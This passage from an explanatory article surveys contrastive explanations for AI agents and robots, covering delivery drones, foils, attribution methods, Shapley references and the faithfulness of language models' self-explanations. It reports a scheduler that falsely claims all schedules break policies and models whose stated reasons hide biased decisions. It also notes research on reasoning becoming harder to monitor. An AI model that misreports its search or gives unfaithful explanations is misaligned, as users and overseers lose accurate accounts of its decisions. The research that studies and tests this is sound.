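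Another user asks why Howard doesn't have the day shift on 8 February. Howard has no preferences of his own, so the program has to check whether the change would disrupt anybody else's schedule. It stops searching after five seconds and uses the best schedule it has found, in which Yanni has to work a night shift against her wishes. It then tells the user that *all* possible schedules would break policies, though the unfinished search doesn't establish this. The explanation includes a note that other schedules might break different policies, but omits the possibility that one might break none. A faithful explanation would be that the program found no better schedule in the time it had.

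In *Normative Narrator*, Neufeld and van Berkel describe a taxi that has to break a rule whatever it does. A passenger wants to go east to a hotel, but a hurricane has arrived and the shelter is to the west. The taxi goes west, and the passenger demands to know why.

The taxi learned to drive by trial and error, from rewards. A separate program checks each possible move against the rules and lets the taxi choose only among the moves that break the fewest:

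| Rule | West, to the shelter | East, to the hotel |
|---|---|---|
| In an emergency, be somewhere safe | Broken | Broken |
| If not yet safe, head for safety | Kept | Broken |
| With a passenger on board, be at the destination | Broken | Broken |
| If not yet at the destination, head for it | Broken | Kept |
| Rules broken | 3 | 3 |

The taxi breaks two of these rules because it can't reach either place immediately. Going west and going east break the same number of rules in total, so the program compares the values behind the rules. Going west puts safety before duty, going east does the opposite, and the designers have ranked safety higher. The accurate explanation for the passenger is that the taxi went west because safety outranks duty. It would be wrong to say that it went west because going east was forbidden, since going west broke just as many rules.

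To create this conflict, Neufeld and van Berkel left out a rule that would have excused the taxi from its duty in an emergency. The order of the checks also has a weakness, because the ranking matters only when the totals are equal. If the designers added one more rule about serving passengers promptly, going west would break four rules and going east would break three. The taxi would then drive into the hurricane and explain that it was breaking as few rules as possible.

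Even a correct explanation covers only part of the taxi's decision. If both checks leave several moves, the taxi picks one based on what it has learned about rewards, and the rules can't explain that choice.

### When the agent picks the wrong foil

All these methods can give a correct answer to a question nobody asked if they use the wrong foil. In one of Winikoff's test cases, a robot cooking a pancake flips it with a spatula once the first side is ready. The program used throwing the pancake as the foil, so its answer was "I did this because I have a spatula." The full explanation also mentioned that the first side was ready, but the filter removed this because it applies to both ways of flipping.

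Anyone who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake *now* instead of letting it cook needed the factor that the filter removed. In Winikoff's study, people preferred the full explanation in this case, and Winikoff suggests this was because the foil was unexpected.

The same problem probably affected a rescue drone in the study. The drone had agreed to guide a rescuer, but its battery was low, so it flew towards a charging station. The program contrasted flying there with charging the battery, and explained that the drone was not yet at the station. An onlooker would more likely have expected the drone to guide the rescuer. Only the full explanation mentioned the low battery, which was the reason it didn't. People preferred the full explanation here too.

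A wrong foil wastes a few words and may also lead the agent to omit the one fact the user needs, because the filter keeps only what matters to the foil.

Agents could make fewer of these mistakes if they guessed foils as people do. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked "Why"*, gave 200 people 15 very short stories, such as one in which Sally opens a window in a hot room. One group read the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose what the asker had meant by it. The other three groups chose among possible events instead, and each answered a different question about them:

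| Question to the group | Correlation with the foils people chose |
|---|---|
| What could happen next? (before they knew the outcome) | 0.58 |
| What is closest to what happened? | 0.62 |
| What could have happened instead? | 0.82 |

Ex-Plan's preference for similar plans has some support here, but people's sense of what else could have happened predicts the foil much better. Learning the outcome seems to change which alternatives come to mind. If Frank is the one who wants cooler air, people may expect him to act. Once they know that Sally opened the window, they are more likely to wonder why she didn't turn on the air conditioning.

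This is harder to turn into a program. Asking what could have happened instead is already close to asking for the foil, so the strong correlation doesn't show a designer how to compute the answer. Winikoff's valid foils are also things that could have happened instead, but the tree doesn't show which of them a person would think of. A language model might be able to predict that. Besch and Gerstenberg found that GPT-5.2 picked the most popular human choice in 10 of the 15 stories and the older Llama-3.1-70B did so in 12. However, participants had to assume that the asker knew everything they did, while an operator often asks because the drone has information the operator lacks.

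The safest approach is to let the user state the foil, as Winikoff recommends. Ex-Plan requires this, as does the system by Krarup and colleagues. The user has to describe the alternative in terms the agent can process, which is easy with a menu of packages but harder if the operator has only a vague sense that the drone should be somewhere else.

If the agent has to guess the foil, it should at least name its guess. "I did this because I have a spatula" doesn't show that the robot is comparing using the spatula with throwing the pancake. If the robot said it used the spatula instead of throwing the pancake, the listener would notice the misunderstanding and could ask again. For the same reason, Mualla and colleagues' drones should keep "and not to package 1" in their messages.

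## What an explanation must contain to be useful

Naming the foil adds four words to drone 1's message ("instead of package 1"), and giving the reason adds seven more. Whether these words are worth reading depends on the balance Mualla and colleagues seek between simplicity and adequacy. A simple explanation takes little of the listener's attention, and an adequate one includes everything the listener needs to understand the situation.

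Simplicity and adequacy conflict because adding information usually adds words. "Drone 1 is moving to package 2" is simple, but it is inadequate for an operator who saw the drone heading for package 1. The 43-word full explanation would satisfy almost anyone, but an operator who reads it may miss what the other nine drones are doing. The conflict is only partial, because a fact the operator already knows makes a message longer without making it more adequate. Replacing that fact with one the operator doesn't know improves the message without lengthening it.

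*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on agents that plan, offers a way to measure something close to adequacy. The operator has their own picture of the drone's situation, and in that picture some plans look better than others. An explanation changes the picture. It is complete if the drone's plan now looks at least as good as any alternative:

```
C(π, M) = C*(M)
```

Here `M` is the operator's picture after the explanation, `C(π, M)` is the cost of the drone's plan π in that picture, and `C*(M)` is the cost of the best plan in it. The book uses an explanation's length as a rough measure of how hard it is to understand.

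Suppose the operator thinks package 1 is still waiting nearby, so flying to package 2 looks wasteful. Once they learn that another drone has delivered package 1, package 2 looks like the best choice, so that single fact is a complete explanation. But suppose package 3 is even closer and too heavy for drone 1. If the operator then notices package 3 on the map without knowing its weight, they will be puzzled again. The book calls an explanation monotonic if no remaining difference between the operator's picture and the drone's can undo it in this way. A monotonic explanation would have to mention the weight of package 3, in case the operator noticed the package.

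### Telling people what they already know

The maxims of conversation that Winikoff used to shorten an agent's answers also help explain why extra information can do harm. Under these maxims, which Grice (1975) set out in *Logic and Conversation*, speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more, say only what they believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear, brief and orderly. He compares the rule about quantity to mending a car. If you need four screws, you expect your helper to hand you four, not two or six.

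Grice was unsure whether he needed a separate rule against saying too much, since one could argue that it only wastes time. But he noticed that it can also mislead, because listeners assume the extra information has a point. In one of his examples, someone asks how a friend is getting on in his new job at a bank and is told that he is doing well, likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The last part is true, but it makes the listener wonder whether the friend is dishonest.

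Experiments in *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences* (Kravtchenko and Demberg, 2022) found that people read extra meaning into statements that tell them nothing new. For example, people who hear that Lisa went swimming and brought her swimsuit may infer that she usually forgets it. This evidence is indirect because participants rated how typical the behaviour was. As *What inferences do people actually make upon encountering informationally redundant utterances?* points out, they were never asked what they had inferred.

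If a drone reported that it was flying to package 2 "with all its rotors working", the operator would probably suspect a recent fault. An unnecessary contrast can mislead in the same way. If drone 1 was always going to collect package 2, adding "instead of package 1" suggests a change of plan that never happened. Avoiding such misunderstandings seems a stronger reason to use normal explanations in normal situations than saving a few words.

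Repeating a known fact can also fail to answer the listener's question. *Finding Uncommon Ground* describes a household robot that helps bake a birthday cake. The cake has to stay cool until the party, but it is too big for the fridge, so the robot puts it on the patio. When the user asks why, the robot could truthfully answer that the cake needs to stay cool. But the user already knows that, and sees it as a reason to put the cake in the fridge.

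The right answer depends on what the user doesn't know. Someone who doesn't realise how big the cake is needs to hear that it won't fit in the fridge. Someone who knows that, but expected the robot to use the hallway, needs to hear that the patio is cooler. Spillner and colleagues propose that the robot track how much evidence it has that the user knows each fact. A fact the user told the robot gets the most support, one the robot knows the user has perceived gets less, and one the user has only gone along with in the past gets less still. The robot then gives the fact with the least support as its explanation.

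This would let a robot give a useful reason without knowing the foil. However, the proposal is untested, and several facts could have no support. A drone's operator may be unaware of hundreds of facts, so the drone would have to search only those that affected its decision, as Spillner and colleagues intend.

### What people want to hear about a surprising action

Wang and colleagues asked people which facts they found useful. Their 33 participants were students, doctoral researchers and faculty members, and 70 per cent were aged 25 to 34. Each read at least three of six short scenarios in which a kitchen robot did something unexpected, such as opening the dishwasher before collecting the cups. They said whether they wanted an explanation, and rated both their surprise and the usefulness of six possible explanations from 1 to 5.

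In 120 answers, the odds of wanting an explanation rose by a factor of 3.3 for each point of surprise (95 per cent confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). If the analysis used the ratings as participants gave them, the published figures imply that about 42 per cent of people who were not at all surprised would still want an explanation, compared with about 89 per cent of those who rated their surprise at 3.

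The six explanations differed in content. The examples here paraphrase those for the dishwasher, and the ratings are averages over all the scenarios:

| Content | Example | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Bare action | I'm opening the dishwasher. | 1.53 |
| Overall goal | I have to load the used cups. | 1.59 |
| All current intentions | I'm going to open the dishwasher, load the cups, shut the door and start the machine. | 3.34 |
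| All current beliefs | The table has used cups on it, they belong in the dishwasher, it's shut, and I can't open it with my hands full. | 3.88 |
| Key circumstances and a later step | It's shut, I can't open it with my hands full, so I'm opening it now and will fetch the cups next. | 4.06 |
| Key circumstances | It's shut, and I can't open it with my hands full, so I'm opening it now. | 4.38 |

The bare action and the overall goal scored badly because participants already knew both. The scenario had told them what the robot was doing, and the user had given it the task. The list of beliefs scored half a point less than the key circumstances. It contains the two facts that explain the robot's behaviour, but also two obvious ones about the cups. The lower score fits Grice's rule about quantity, but the list also leaves out the action, so the obvious facts may not account for the whole difference.

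Normal explanations can still be useful, despite the low score for the bare action. Every scenario was meant to surprise participants, and they rated the explanations straight after being asked whether they wanted to know *why* the robot had acted as it did. For an operator checking where drone 4 is going, "Drone 4 is moving to package 6" answers the question. The sample was also small and academic, and the 120 answers came from only 33 people, so they are not all independent.

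### Whether the contrast was implicit

The best-rated explanation, which averaged 4.38 out of 5, doesn't name a foil. The robot doesn't say that it is opening the dishwasher instead of collecting the cups. On the face of it, this counts against contrastive explanations.

But the message makes little sense without the foil. The robot can't open the door with its hands full, which is a reason not to collect the cups first but would be irrelevant to someone who had expected it to wash the cups by hand. Participants were given most of the foil in the questionnaire, where they were asked whether they wanted to know why the robot had chosen to open the dishwasher *first*, so they could complete the contrast themselves.

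So the survey supports choosing the reason by comparison with what the user expected, but it doesn't show whether the robot should also state that expectation. To find out, Wang and colleagues would have needed a seventh explanation that gave the same circumstances and added "instead of collecting the cups".

### An algorithm for the key circumstances

Wang and colleagues also designed an algorithm to select the content automatically. Once their expected-successor rule has marked an action as surprising, the algorithm works in two stages:

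1. It collects the conditions of the plans that led to the action, going up from smaller plans to the larger ones they serve.
2. It goes through the current plan from the surprising action onwards until it finds a step that changes one of those conditions. It returns the conditions together with the steps up to that point.

Suppose the robot is carrying out a plan to store used cups, which applies when there are used cups on the table. This plan includes a smaller one to open the dishwasher, which applies when the door is shut and consists of going to the dishwasher and opening it. The user is surprised to see the robot go to the dishwasher. The algorithm collects the conditions for both plans. Going to the dishwasher changes neither condition, but opening the door changes the second, so the algorithm stops at that step. The robot can then explain that there are used cups on the table and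 the dishwasher is shut, so it is going to the dishwasher to open it.

This explanation omits the fact that the robot can't open the door with its hands full, which is the most important part of the explanation people liked best. The algorithm misses this fact because it collects only the conditions of plans, and this is a requirement of the action of opening the door. The user learns why the robot has to open the door but not why it has to do so *before* fetching the cups. The explanation also mentions the cups on the table, which the user already knows about.

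The formula for the first stage has a smaller error. Wang and colleagues describe it as including the current plan, but as written the formula covers only the larger plans above the current one. In this example, it would leave out the shut door and keep the cups. Adding the current plan to the formula is easy. Adding the requirements of actions would take more care, because most of them are trivial, such as having to be at the dishwasher to open it. The robot could use the foil to choose among them, by checking which requirement would have caused trouble if it had collected the cups first and mentioning only that one.

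### Helping people find a fault

Liking an explanation is different from being able to use it. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested whether people could work out what had gone wrong with a robot and how to fix it. In a simulated kitchen, the robot had to move an object such as a milk carton from the table to the counter, and it failed for one of six reasons. When something hid the object from view, for example, participants got one of these messages, depending on their group:

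| Content | Message |
|---|---|
| Nothing | None |
| Failed action | The robot couldn't find the object. |
| Failed action and cause | The robot couldn't find the object because something is hiding it. |
| Last success and failed action | The robot finished scanning the area but couldn't find the object. |
| All three | The robot finished scanning the area but couldn't find the object because something is hiding it. |

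Participants first watched six failures without any explanation, then twelve more with their group's message. The researchers measured how much each person improved. They excluded ten people who had made no mistakes in the first round, which left 70 in the analysis.

Knowing the cause of the failure helped most clearly. People who heard it improved significantly more at identifying the failure than those who heard only which action had failed or those who heard nothing. They also improved more at choosing a solution than those who heard nothing. Hearing about the last successful action helped compared with hearing nothing, presumably because it ruled out faults in the earlier steps. Das and colleagues recommend including both the cause and the last successful action, but they report no significant advantage over the cause alone. With only 13 to 15 people per group, the experiment could easily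 have failed to detect one.

These messages have no foil in the usual sense, but when the robot fails, the foil is obvious because everybody expected it to succeed. Das and colleagues note that they let the explanations be as long as necessary, so the study doesn't show how much detail a busy person could use.

Later work mostly supports explaining causes but makes the advice less general. In *REX* (2024), robots repaired their own failures, and participants found detailed reasons for the problem and the repair more helpful than a message that gave only the type of problem. In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023), people filled a shelf together with a real robot. Whether they resolved a failure depended on the type of failure and the level of explanation, and their satisfaction also depended on what the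 robot had told them in earlier rounds. A message that would be too short the first time a fault occurs can therefore be adequate the third time.

### Whether more detail is better

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) expected a moderate amount of detail to work best. They gave 17 people without a computer science background up to eight song recommendations each, with explanations on paper. The explanations varied in soundness (how truthfully each part described the system) and completeness (how much of the system they described). Low soundness meant presenting a simpler model than the one that had chosen the songs, so it is closely related to unfaithfulness.

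| Soundness | Completeness | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the four best scores for understanding, and the most trust |
| Medium | Medium | Most scores among the lowest |
| High | Low | Poor understanding and many requests for clarification |
| Low | High | Best balance of benefit and effort, but the least trust |

Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness matters more than soundness, and that explanations with plenty of both are a surprisingly good choice. But even with a complete list of the information the system used, every participant at some point assumed that it used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice.

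The study has little bearing on an operator with ten drones. Each group had only four or five people, who had up to two hours to learn how one system worked in general. Mualla and colleagues similarly object that nothing in the study was demanding enough to overwhelm anybody. In their own earlier drone experiments, participants preferred more detail until it overwhelmed them, and filtered explanations then worked better.

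Other findings suggest that more detail does not always help. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), longer explanations of house-price predictions made it harder for people to work out what the model would predict. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), neither a text explanation nor one with a graph significantly improved people's understanding of group recommendations, compared with no explanation.

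The 58 software users in *How Does Users' App Knowledge Influence the Preferred Level of Detail* (2025) favoured short texts with moderate detail. On the very small screens in *Less or More* (2025), 30 participants complained of too much text, and 28 wanted more control over the length. A short message that the operator can expand would suit both groups, provided the short version includes whatever would prompt the operator to expand it.

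### When ten drones report at once

An operator with ten drones may get ten messages at the same time. HAExA's assistant agent has two ways of reducing them.

With the static filter, each drone gives its message a priority, and the assistant removes every message below a fixed priority threshold, regardless of how many drones are reporting.

The adaptive filter depends on how many messages there are. It has three thresholds, which Mualla and colleagues label L, M and H, presumably for low, medium and high. They set the values by trial. Suppose these are 3, 6 and 8:

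| Messages | Threshold passed | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | None | Leaves them alone |
| 4–6 | L | Turns contrastive messages into normal ones |
| 7–8 | M | Reduces the number of messages |
| 9 or more | H | Does both |

Because the table treats the thresholds as separate bands, the contrast oddly disappears at four messages, comes back at seven and disappears again at nine. If the rules are cumulative instead, the assistant already does both above M, so H has no purpose.

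On either reading, the filter can remove contrasts when the operator most needs them. Suppose a fire closes warehouse 3 while six drones are carrying packages there. Each diverts to another warehouse and prepares a contrastive message, such as "Drone 1 is moving to warehouse 5 instead of warehouse 3, because warehouse 3 is closed." The other four drones report routine progress. With ten messages to handle, the assistant discards some and converts the remaining contrastive ones to normal ones. If it removes the reasons along with the foils, the operator reads "Drone 1 is moving to warehouse 5", as on an ordinary delivery, even though six of the ten drones have changed course.

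Abnormal events make drones send messages, so an event that affects many drones pushes the count over the thresholds by itself. Routine messages can also do this. If only drone 1 changes its plan while nine others report normal progress, their messages cause drone 1's explanation to lose its contrast. The static filter would avoid this if drones gave contrastive messages a high priority, but it would then let all six messages through in the fire.

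A better filter would remove the four routine messages first and combine the other six:

- Six drones are moving to other warehouses instead of warehouse 3, because a fire has closed it.

This takes 17 words, whereas six separate normal messages would take 42 and leave out the fire. Mualla and colleagues suggest that the assistant could combine messages when there are many drones, but the thresholds are based only on the number of messages, so the assistant can't use them to decide which ones belong together.

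### The least each message can contain

A normal message has to identify the agent and its next action. It needs a reason only if the listener would otherwise assume a wrong one. "Drone 4 is moving to charging station C" is enough when the battery is low, because the operator will assume that is the reason. The same message would mislead the operator if the real reason were an overheating motor.

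A contrastive message needs three parts, and drone 1's message has no others:

| Part | Drone 1's message | What the operator would miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent is doing | Drone 1 is moving to package 2 | Where the drone is going now |
| The foil | instead of package 1 | Which plan has changed |
| The difference between them | because another drone has delivered package 1 | Whether package 1 still needs collecting |

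The drone can leave out the foil if the operator has just named it in a question, but it must still state the difference rather than a reason that would apply equally to package 1.

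## Explaining learned models against a baseline

A neural network consists of millions or billions of unlabelled numbers that training has adjusted until the outputs are useful, so it lacks the log of beliefs and plans that a BDI agent has. If a network flew drone 1, no list of intentions would record the trip it had just given up. Anyone who wants a contrastive explanation has to construct both the reason and the baseline that supplies the foil.

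One option is to estimate the missing beliefs. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tried this with agents in simple text-based grid worlds. It estimated the agents' beliefs from their reports and internal activity, and how they valued each action from their choices. Some failures seemed to arise because the agents made poor use of information they had, so even a correct estimate of a belief may not explain an action. For example, a network could register that another drone has delivered package 1 and still turn towards package 2 for some other reason.

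### Which words made the difference

Another approach, called attribution, estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output. A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a score for how well it would continue the text. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) makes attribution contrastive by estimating how much each input word contributed to the difference between two of these scores.

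In one example, the early language model GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary attribution usually picks out the last input word, here "from", which calls for a word ending in "-ing". That explains why the model chose "barking" over "bark", but not why it chose "barking" over "crying" or "walking", which also end in "-ing".

One of their methods erases an input word and measures how far each score falls:

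```
contribution = (fall in the score of the fact) − (fall in the score of the foil)
```

With some invented scores, the calculation looks like this:

| Word erased | Fall for "barking" | Fall for "crying" | Fall for "walking" | "Barking" rather than "crying" | "Barking" rather than "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| dog | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| from | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

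"From" has the largest effect on "barking", but it supports both foils just as much, so it drops out of the contrast, much as a shared cause does under Lipton's Difference Condition. The model predicted "barking" rather than "crying" because of "dog", and rather than "walking" because of "stop". The same two words stood out in Yin and Neubig's real scores. Erasing words means running the model again for each one, so they also developed two faster methods, which measure how sensitive the difference in scores is to small changes in each word.

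The explanations were tested on sentences in which grammar determines the right word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" rules out "herself", so a good explanation should pick out "teenagers". Contrastive methods generally found such words more reliably than ordinary methods did, especially when the deciding word was far from the predicted one.

The explanations helped people less. Ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two words GPT-2 had ranked higher. They were right 61 per cent of the time without an explanation, 63 to 64 per cent with an ordinary one and 65 to 66 per cent with a contrastive one. When GPT-2 had ranked the wrong word higher, which is when people would most want an explanation, the students were right only 52 per cent of the time with contrastive explanations, barely above chance.

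Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied the idea to mistakes on standard benchmarks. In one task, the small model Qwen3-0.6B had to write a Shakespearean itinerary for a trip to Japan without any commas, but it put a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". With "and" as the foil, the attribution showed that the word "commas" in the instructions did not count against the comma, though it clearly did in a larger model of the same family. Giving too little weight to relevant words was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. Masking the most influential parts of the input, about two words or word fragments on average, was enough to turn the model away from its error.

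However, most failures had no usable foil. Tan and colleagues looked for the first wrong word and a replacement that would have put the model back on course. They found a pair that met their criteria in 41 per cent of the mathematical failures but only 17 to 21 per cent of failures on the other benchmarks, which covered coding, following instructions and longer tasks for agents. When an agent goes wrong gradually over thousands of words, there may be no single word whose replacement would have prevented the failure.

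Mathematics had the most usable pairs, but the explanations also failed most often there. In one case, a model calculating 1.0175 to the power of 20 had written "1.4" and continued with 0 instead of 1. Knowing which digits of the input influenced that choice doesn't show where the calculation went wrong.

### Choosing the reference input

A model that assesses loans needs some number for the applicant's income, so an attribution method can't simply delete the income as it could delete a word from a sentence. Many methods instead replace it with a value from another input, called the reference. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) shows that different references give different explanations of the same decision.

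In one example, a removals firm uses a model that gives applicants a score of 1, a recommendation, if they are male and good at lifting, and 0 otherwise. Shapley values, a method from game theory, can divide the credit for a recommended applicant's score among the features. One starts from a reference applicant, changes the features one at a time to match the recommended applicant's, notes how much each change raises the score, and averages each feature's results over every possible order.

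Suppose the reference is a woman who lifts poorly. If her sex is changed first, the score stays at 0 until her lifting is changed too, which raises it to 1. If her lifting is changed first, the change of sex raises the score. Each feature raises the score in one of the two orders, so each gets half the credit. If the reference is a man who lifts poorly, only the lifting differs, so it gets all the credit.

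| Reference | Credit for being male | Credit for lifting |
|---|---|---|
| Woman who lifts poorly | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Man who lifts poorly | 0 | 1 |
| Woman who lifts well | 1 | 0 |
| Man who lifts well | 0 | 0 |
| Average over the firm's applicants | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The averages are for an assumed applicant pool of 10 per cent women who lift poorly, 40 per cent men who lift poorly and 50 per cent men who lift well. KernelSHAP, a widely used program, reports these averages. Sex seems hardly to matter in them, although the model would reject every woman. Being male gets little credit because nine out of ten reference applicants are also men, and comparing one man with another can't reveal discrimination against women.

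Averaging can also hide large effects that cancel out. In a model that forecasts bicycle rentals, the hour of the day got an average credit of only 3 rentals towards a forecast of 210. Yet it was the most important factor in more than 60 per cent of the individual comparisons. It raised the forecast relative to some references and lowered it relative to others.

Merrick and Taly recommend that the person who wants the explanation choose the references. A student who asks why an essay got a B+ should see it compared with essays that got an A−, rather than with every essay in the pile. Merrick and Taly call relevant references "norms". *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that they draw on a 1986 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller, which introduced norm theory, the idea that people judge an event against the alternatives it brings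 to mind.

The choice of baseline also matters in a real loan model, which gave one high-income applicant a 0.28 risk of default, high enough for rejection. When the baseline was all applicants, the person's income, credit score and debts contributed almost nothing to that figure. When it was accepted applicants, whose average risk was 0.05, the three together accounted for about 0.07 of the difference. The applicant presumably wants to know why the lender rejected them rather than accepting them, so the second comparison answers their question. An analyst who keeps the software's default setting may get the first comparison instead.

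### Explaining only the large errors

Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2020), in *Why Does My Model Fail?*, use a baseline to decide when to explain as well as what to say. Analysts at the Dutch retailer Ahold Delhaize wanted to know why a model that forecast each store's sales was sometimes badly wrong. The method explains a forecast only if its error is unusually large:

```
error > Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1)
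```

A quarter of all errors are smaller than Q1, and three quarters are smaller than Q3. If Q1 were €20,000 and Q3 were €60,000, the method would explain errors above €120,000. The large error is then the fact, and a reasonable forecast is the foil.

The explanation takes four steps:

1. An existing attribution program, LIME, picks the five inputs that mattered most to the forecast.
2. For each of these inputs, the method draws 10,000 random values from the range that is usual among reasonable forecasts. It puts each value into the store's data and leaves the other inputs alone.
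3. It runs the model on every altered version and keeps those whose forecast is close enough to the store's actual sales.
4. It calculates a "reasonable range" for each input, which is the average among the versions it kept, plus or minus one standard deviation. It also reports whether the forecast rises or falls as the input increases.

For one store, the result was:

| Input | Actual value | Reasonable range |
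|---|---|---|
| Contract hours | 9,628 | 4,140–6,565 |
| Advertising costs | 18,161 | 8,290–15,322 |
| Transactions | 97,332 | 51,219–75,600 |
| Employees | 226 | 95–153 |
| Floor area | 2,014 | 972–1,725 |

This store was far outside the range on every input. The table shows which inputs would have led the *model* to forecast what this store actually sold. It doesn't mean that a smaller store would have sold the same amount. The analyst might also think that all five values had to change, but the method changed only one at a time.

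Lucic and colleagues assume that unusual inputs cause large errors. In their data, all five inputs were outside the reasonable range for 48 per cent of the large errors, but also for 24 per cent of the reasonable forecasts. Only about 4 per cent of forecasts had large errors, so when all five inputs are out of range, the chance of a large error is still about 8 per cent. The explanation describes how the store is unusual, but most stores that are unusual in this way get reasonable forecasts. The method also needs the actual sales, so it can't warn an analyst in advance.

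The user study drew its participants from the company and the University of Amsterdam. Of these, 44 saw the explanations and 31 saw none. Those who saw explanations correctly judged whether a forecast would have a large error 84 per cent of the time, and 75 per cent succeeded in changing the inputs to get a reasonable forecast. The other group couldn't attempt these tasks, so there are no scores for comparison. People who saw the explanations agreed significantly more that they understood why the model made large errors. They were not significantly more willing to trust the model or support its use, which seems reasonable, since the explanations didn't improve the forecasts.

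### When a language model explains itself

An agent built on a language model can give fluent explanations, including contrastive ones. But it writes them the same way it writes any other text, and nothing guarantees that they are faithful. Many of these agents also write out their reasoning before they act, which looks like a BDI agent's log but is less dependable.

Wang (2026) studied this in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, using a poker simulator that could check each of an agent's decisions against a correct one. In about a third of the interpretable errors by an agent running on Haiku, a small Anthropic model, the agent estimated the relevant quantities correctly, restated its own rule, and then drew a conclusion that contradicted the rule. Nearly all of these slips were overly cautious. When Wang told the agent to apply the rule mechanically, the slips fell from 13.9 to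 6.8 per cent of decisions. If such an agent cited its rule as the reason for folding, its explanation would be plausible but false.

*Project Ariadne* (2026) altered agents' reasoning directly. One agent had to accept the premise that humans do not cause global warming, yet its final answer barely changed. The study concludes that the written reasoning only justified an answer the model would have given anyway. That may be right, but the agent might instead have reasoned well without writing it down, by recognising the premise as false and ignoring it.

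Future models may also write out less of their reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Changing the cited condition

One can test a contrastive explanation without seeing any reasoning. Suppose a language model controls drone 1 and reports that the drone is moving to package 2 instead of package 1 because another drone has delivered package 1. A tester can save everything the model received, change only the status of package 1 to "waiting", and run the model again in a fresh session without its earlier answer.

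| The drone now goes to | What this suggests |
|---|---|
| Package 1 | The explanation was probably right |
| Package 2 | The delivery did not make the difference by itself |
| The charging station | The delivery affected the decision, but the stated contrast was wrong |

An explanation can fail this test and still give a real reason. For example, if the drone's shift had ended and its battery was low, either one alone would have sent it back to base.

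An explanation can also pass by luck. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that removing a comma can change a language model's output. The tester should therefore also make changes that ought to be irrelevant, such as rewording the weather report, and see how often the drone switches anyway.

Changing something the explanation does not mention can expose a hidden reason. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, citing the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When they swapped the sexes, that principle still favoured going straight on, but the model chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

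That case is not typical. The same study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar questions, on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Other language models tried to predict each model's second answer, with and without its explanation of the first. The explanations eliminated 11 to 37 per cent of the prediction errors. For example, a rise in accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent would eliminate 30 per cent of the errors. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models, even stronger models, that had given the same answer, so the models seem to have some knowledge of their own decisions. But 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations misled all five predictors.

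Models do worse when they have to say exactly what would have changed their answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical clinician whose model rates a 60-year-old man with a blood pressure of 135 as at high risk of heart disease. The clinician asks what would have made the risk low, and the model answers a blood pressure of 110. The researchers tested such claims by giving seven models the altered cases.

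When the models could choose any change, their claims were nearly always correct. On questions about whether someone earned more than $50,000, 97 per cent of the changes reversed the answer. But many changes were much larger than necessary. Asked what would have made a house expensive, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house available, with 10,000 square feet and four bathrooms, in 46 per cent of cases. The model would have called that house expensive, but this reveals almost nothing about how it judged the original one. When the models were asked for the smallest change that would work, the success rate on the income questions fell to 36 per cent, usually because they changed too little.

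More recent results look better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), ten open models edited short texts to reverse their own judgments, for instance by replacing "dull" with "engaging" in a film review. On the reviews, the smallest Llama model succeeded 4 per cent of the time on average and the largest 89 per cent. Across all the tests, each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate. The prompts asked for minimal edits and the researchers measured how similar the texts remained, but didn't check whether a smaller edit would have worked. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues did check this and found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success.

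Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to list the decisive words before editing them. The edits then more closely matched the words people considered important but didn't reverse the models' judgments more reliably, so an explanation can become more convincing to people without becoming more faithful.

For a drone, these results matter most when the cited condition is a quantity. Suppose it reports that it is going to charge instead of collecting package 1 because its battery is at 30 per cent. If a tester raises the battery to 100 per cent and the drone collects the package, the battery level did affect the decision. But the drone might also have gone to charge at 60 per cent, so an operator who concludes that 40 per cent is enough for a delivery could be wrong. To find where the decision changes, the tester would have to try the values in between rather than rely on the model's own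 report.

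## Whether contrastive explanations help people more

If a tester changes the status of package 1 and the drone changes course, that is good evidence that the drone gave its real reason. The explanation may still not help the operator. To find out whether it does, researchers have to compare people who get contrastive explanations with people who get something else, and the result depends heavily on what the second group gets.

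### Contrastive messages against normal ones

Mualla and colleagues compared normal and contrastive messages in a study of 90 volunteers aged 18 to 45, whom they recruited through mailing lists and social networks and divided at random into three groups of 30. Everyone watched the same videos of the delivery simulation, in which the drones delivered 30 packages and ran into 12 problems, such as a low battery or a damaged package. The first group got normal messages through the static filter, which removes messages below a fixed priority. The second got normal messages through the adaptive filter, which responds to the number of messages. The third also had the adaptive filter, but its drones used contrastive messages in abnormal situations.

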